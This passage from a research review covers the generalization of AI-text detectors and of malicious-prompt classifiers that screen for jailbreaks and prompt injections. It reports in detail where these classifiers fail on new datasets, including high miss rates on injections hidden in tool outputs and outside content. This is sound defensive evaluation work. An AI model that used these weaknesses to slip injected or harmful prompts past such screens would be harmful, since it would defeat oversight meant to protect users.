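The paper's proofs assume that the detector's decision on human texts varies only with their typicality. If so, moving the threshold cannot make the detector treat formal and informal writers equally. But the assumption conflicts with Smirnov's own measurements, in which the decision uses 3 to 10 directions on out-of-distribution text. It also fails for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where a new threshold cut the share of *New York Times* articles wrongly flagged as AI-written from 61% to 16% while the detector still caught 90% of AI text.

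Labelled examples of formal human writing reduced the share of formal essays flagged from 68% to 42% at the threshold for unseen generators. With the frozen-feature probe, a few dozen such examples reduced the bias without making detection worse. The harm can shift to groups without labelled examples, so a developer needs examples from each group. The evidence therefore best supports a trade-off between detection and bias for developers who lack such examples, not for all detectors.

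*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a more hopeful result by Borile and Abrate, who made a fine-tuned BERT detector more accurate on out-of-distribution text by suppressing neurons that responded to domain or style. This does not necessarily make the detector fairer to formal writers.

### New domains cause more trouble than new generators

Smirnov's study has one author, and other groups' results support only parts of it. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on frozen Llama-3-8B features with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. Neither method had labels from the test setting. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over four test sets for each kind of shift.

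| What was new in the test | RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B, probes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.853 | 0.974 |
| Language | 0.764 | 0.895 |
| Generator | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| Writing task | 0.788 | 0.892 |

The Llama-3-8B probes outperformed fine-tuned RoBERTa-base in every row of the results, whereas full fine-tuning usually outperformed probes in Smirnov's same-data comparison. Llama-3-8B has more than 60 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base, so better pretrained features could explain the difference. The probes' directions were similar across datasets, which supports the idea that they rely on a shared signal inherited from pretraining. Quaremba and colleagues did not test whether probes using that signal also flag formal human prose.

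A new generator was the mildest of the four shifts. New generators also reduced accuracy less than a new domain did when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to label academic texts as human, AI-written or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% on familiar data, 92.7% on text from new generators and 72.7% on essays from a new domain. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on five other generators in the same domain. In a new domain, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, although ELECTRA's was still at least 0.910.

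On new domains, the detector built by Shen and colleagues erred mainly by flagging human texts as AI-written. When they held out one domain at a time, it gave 60.4% of human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being AI-written. Formality does not fully explain which domains were difficult, since at a 1% false-alarm rate the detector caught fewer AI-written texts in a news collection (27%) than in a collection of short stories (37%), though it caught 72% in scientific writing.

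Fine-tuning can also teach a detector a cue unrelated to the writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that human abstracts in three test collections had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most AI-written ones were a single block. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 F1 on these collections but 0.333 on four collections without this difference, the same score it would get by giving every text the same label. Standardising the formatting before training raised the score on those four from 0.333 to 0.652. This fits Smirnov's account of a residual that doesn't transfer, although the cue here reflects how the texts were collected rather than which model generated them.

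### False accusations in other studies

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native speakers had submitted to an editing service from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common. Detectors based only on predictability flagged nearly all of them, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa detector flagged 93.1%. Binoculars, which adjusts a text's predictability by comparing two language models, flagged 0.0%. This fits the likelihood-ratio argument. However, Park and colleagues converted very different scores to a common scale and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them, so the extreme figures may partly reflect the conversion. They also tested no AI-written texts, so a detector that flagged nothing would still have scored well.

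Professional editing had no consistent effect. It raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the share that MAGE, a fine-tuned classifier, flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%. If editing makes prose more typical, Smirnov's account does not predict the drop with MAGE. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a similar case from 2023, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. After AI revised the essays, the figure fell to 11.6%.

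Commercial detectors are the clearest counterexample. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which are formal and almost certainly written by humans. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of them, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote new abstracts from the same articles, Pangram missed 2.6% of them and GPTZero missed 15.7%. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human texts for AI-written ones, while one commercial system could still detect AI text with false alarms capped at 0.5%.

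These results show that a detector can catch AI-written text without flagging formal human prose. The companies may have trained on large amounts of academic writing and on output from similar generators, so it remains unclear whether a detector could do this without relevant training data.

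## Malicious-prompt classifiers: frozen features that identify the dataset

Quaremba and colleagues' probes on frozen features could still detect AI-written text in new domains. But a probe can also learn to identify which dataset a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of malicious-prompt classifiers.

A malicious-prompt classifier screens the text that a chatbot or AI agent receives. Some malicious prompts ask for harmful content or try to get around the model's safety rules. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has placed in an email or web page for the agent to read. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. He ran each prompt through a language model, kept the activation vector at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe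 on these vectors to predict whether the prompt was malicious or benign.

### Why the dataset gives away the label

Many of the datasets contain only one label. For example, a collection of Enron employees' emails is entirely benign, and one of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot is entirely malicious. For most of the tests, Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17, of which six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

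The single-label datasets contain 61% of the prompts. Given the size and label mix of each dataset, a classifier that recognised only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

The datasets are also easy to tell apart. For example, every password prompt has the same system message. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was 89.1% accurate on the model's activations and 96.6% accurate on features derived from them, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Like Tsou and colleagues' plots of two sets of tweets, this shows that the features differ between sources, but not that the malicious-prompt probe uses the difference.

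### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing, so recognising the dataset helps on the test too. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation prevents this:

1. Set aside every prompt from one dataset.
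2. Train a new probe on the other 16 datasets.
3. Use it to score the prompts that were set aside.
4. Repeat this for each dataset, then compute the accuracy on each one and a single AUROC over all the scores.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

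The gaps range from 8.0 to 16.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranks a benign prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation (AUC 0.996) and in 8.8% when the dataset is new (AUC 0.912). The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better on new datasets, with an AUC of 0.910.

Part of the gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 probes, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Pooling is hard to avoid because a dataset with only malicious prompts has no benign ones to rank them against. Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't depend on pooling, and it also fell. The table shows this accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on the six datasets that have their own test sets.

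| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy with the dataset in training (%) | Accuracy with the dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | Malicious | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron emails | Benign | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets, so single-label datasets do not fully explain the gap. Fomin excluded the sixth, which is 95% malicious.

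Recognising a dataset that contains both malicious and benign prompts does not reveal a prompt's label, so the drop in accuracy there must have another cause. The probe may learn wording that separates malicious from benign prompts in only one dataset, which would be a spurious cue. It may also learn where that dataset's annotators drew the line between the two, which would lower accuracy on datasets whose annotators drew it elsewhere, even if the probe used no spurious cue. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation measures the combined effect.

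The method can also overestimate generalization if a similar dataset remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. Accuracy on the two together was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both.

Averages also hide large differences. On InjecAgent, a dataset made up entirely of malicious injections in the output of an agent's tools, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the prompts and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. A developer can't assume that a probe with a good average will work on a new source.

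### Which features depend on a single dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin trained more probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Each number is a feature, which people can often interpret by reading the texts where it is highest.

Let wⱼ be the probe's weight on feature j when it is trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight when dataset i is left out. The retention score is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

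rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all datasets, 0.78 without the Enron emails and 0.1 without the password prompts. Dividing the last two weights by the first gives ratios of 0.975 and 0.125. If no other dataset gives a lower ratio, the retention score is 0.125, so most of the weight depends on the password prompts.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a developer who checked only how often each feature was active would have missed them.

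A low retention score is useful for choosing which features to inspect, but it does not prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will lose weight when that dataset is removed. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe, average AUROC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

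### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, all on Llama-3.1-8B except the last.

| Remedy | Change in leave-one-dataset-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
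| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these changes is large, though they are in accuracy and so aren't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC. Removing the directions that identify the dataset reduced accuracy, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The effect also varied widely across datasets, from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4.

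The likely reason is that these directions also carry information about the task. When every prompt in a dataset is malicious, the properties that distinguish it from the other datasets include whatever makes its prompts malicious. The directions accounted for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. LEACE has the same problem when a cue correlates with the label.

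Fomin did not test invariant risk minimisation. Most of these datasets would make poor environments for it, because when all the prompts have the same label, the best classifier gives every prompt that label.

A simpler probe might overfit less to each dataset's quirks, but the evidence is mixed. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) left out one of seven safety benchmarks at a time. A probe based only on the average activations of each class matched an optimised one on the unseen benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.889, but scored 0.043 lower on familiar ones. In Fomin's tests, a different method based on class averages was 5.8 points less accurate than logistic regression on left-out datasets.

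### Comparing a probe with word counts

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same prompts as the probe, but using counts of words or character sequences instead of activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made this comparison with probes trained on one benign and one malicious dataset, so the dataset alone determined the label. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate, and classifiers that counted words and word pairs mostly scored above 95%. On prompts from HarmBench, which are all malicious, the probes classified between 0% and 30.5% as malicious.

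Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased a sample of these prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets.

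XSTest is a harder test for word counts because its 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", use similar alarming vocabulary to its 200 unsafe ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest with four language models, always testing on types of prompt left out of training. He then applied them to OR-Bench, which other researchers had built, to separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful.

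| Test | Probes, range over four models (AUROC) | Best text-only classifier (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, new types of prompt | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |

The probes clearly used more than vocabulary on XSTest, where they led by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

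The threshold did not transfer either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after the language model is trained further, and it mostly did. Applying a probe to a later version of its model lowered AUROC by at most 0.015, whereas moving from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24.

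In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared a probe based on class averages with a text-only baseline of word counts, using leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on eleven datasets about safety or regulatory compliance. Both methods had a mean AUROC of 0.728 on unseen datasets, but their scores differed widely on some individual datasets. On a set of regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and word counts scored 0.523. On legal questions, word counts scored 0.865 and the probe scored 0.549.

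Some probes transfer better than these results suggest. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports relatively good transfer from one safety dataset to three others, although the probes flagged many harmless prompts. One reason to expect difficulty with transfer is that harmful advice was among the weakest features in the feature-strength contests.

### Would full fine-tuning do better?

Full fine-tuning does not remove the problem. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fully fine-tuned a DeBERTa model on synthetic prompts. The model was 100% accurate on a random split, where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On a test set where most attacks belonged to three types absent from training, it was 75.5% accurate, compared with 66.0% for labeling every prompt malicious. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training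 data raised accuracy on part of this test set from 66.7% to 96.5%.

Released detectors show similar gaps. Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested fifteen of them at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark. The detector that did best on the two benchmarks of agents' tool outputs had no training data from either, but its developers had trained it on inputs of the same form.

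A direct comparison requires training both methods on the same data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) come close in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, where they used the same 694 prompts to fine-tune RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to train a linear probe on frozen features from the small embedding model BGE, and to train a word-count classifier. The table shows AUROC averaged over three random splits of the training source.

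| Test set | Word counts | Frozen BGE features | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| A general injection benchmark | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Both fine-tuned models ranked prompts better than the probe on every test set. But on the general injection benchmark, with thresholds chosen on data from the training sources, the probe had a higher F1 (0.72) than both fine-tuned models (0.64). Word counts did best on the test with harmless prompts that resemble injections, even though these prompts contain typical attack vocabulary. The malicious and harmless prompts in that test come from different datasets, so other differences in wording may have helped.

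The probe and the fine-tuned classifiers also used different encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Fomin's comparison does not isolate it either, because he tested two fine-tuned detectors as released, and their developers had trained them on other data. One detector missed 92% of the injections hidden in outside content, and the other flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

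It is not known whether fine-tuning makes a malicious-prompt classifier more or less dependent on recognising the dataset. To test this, researchers could train a probe on an encoder and fully fine-tune a copy of the same encoder, using 16 of the 17 datasets for both, then test both on the remaining dataset and repeat this for every dataset. This would take 17 fine-tuning runs for each model, whereas a logistic regression probe trains in minutes.
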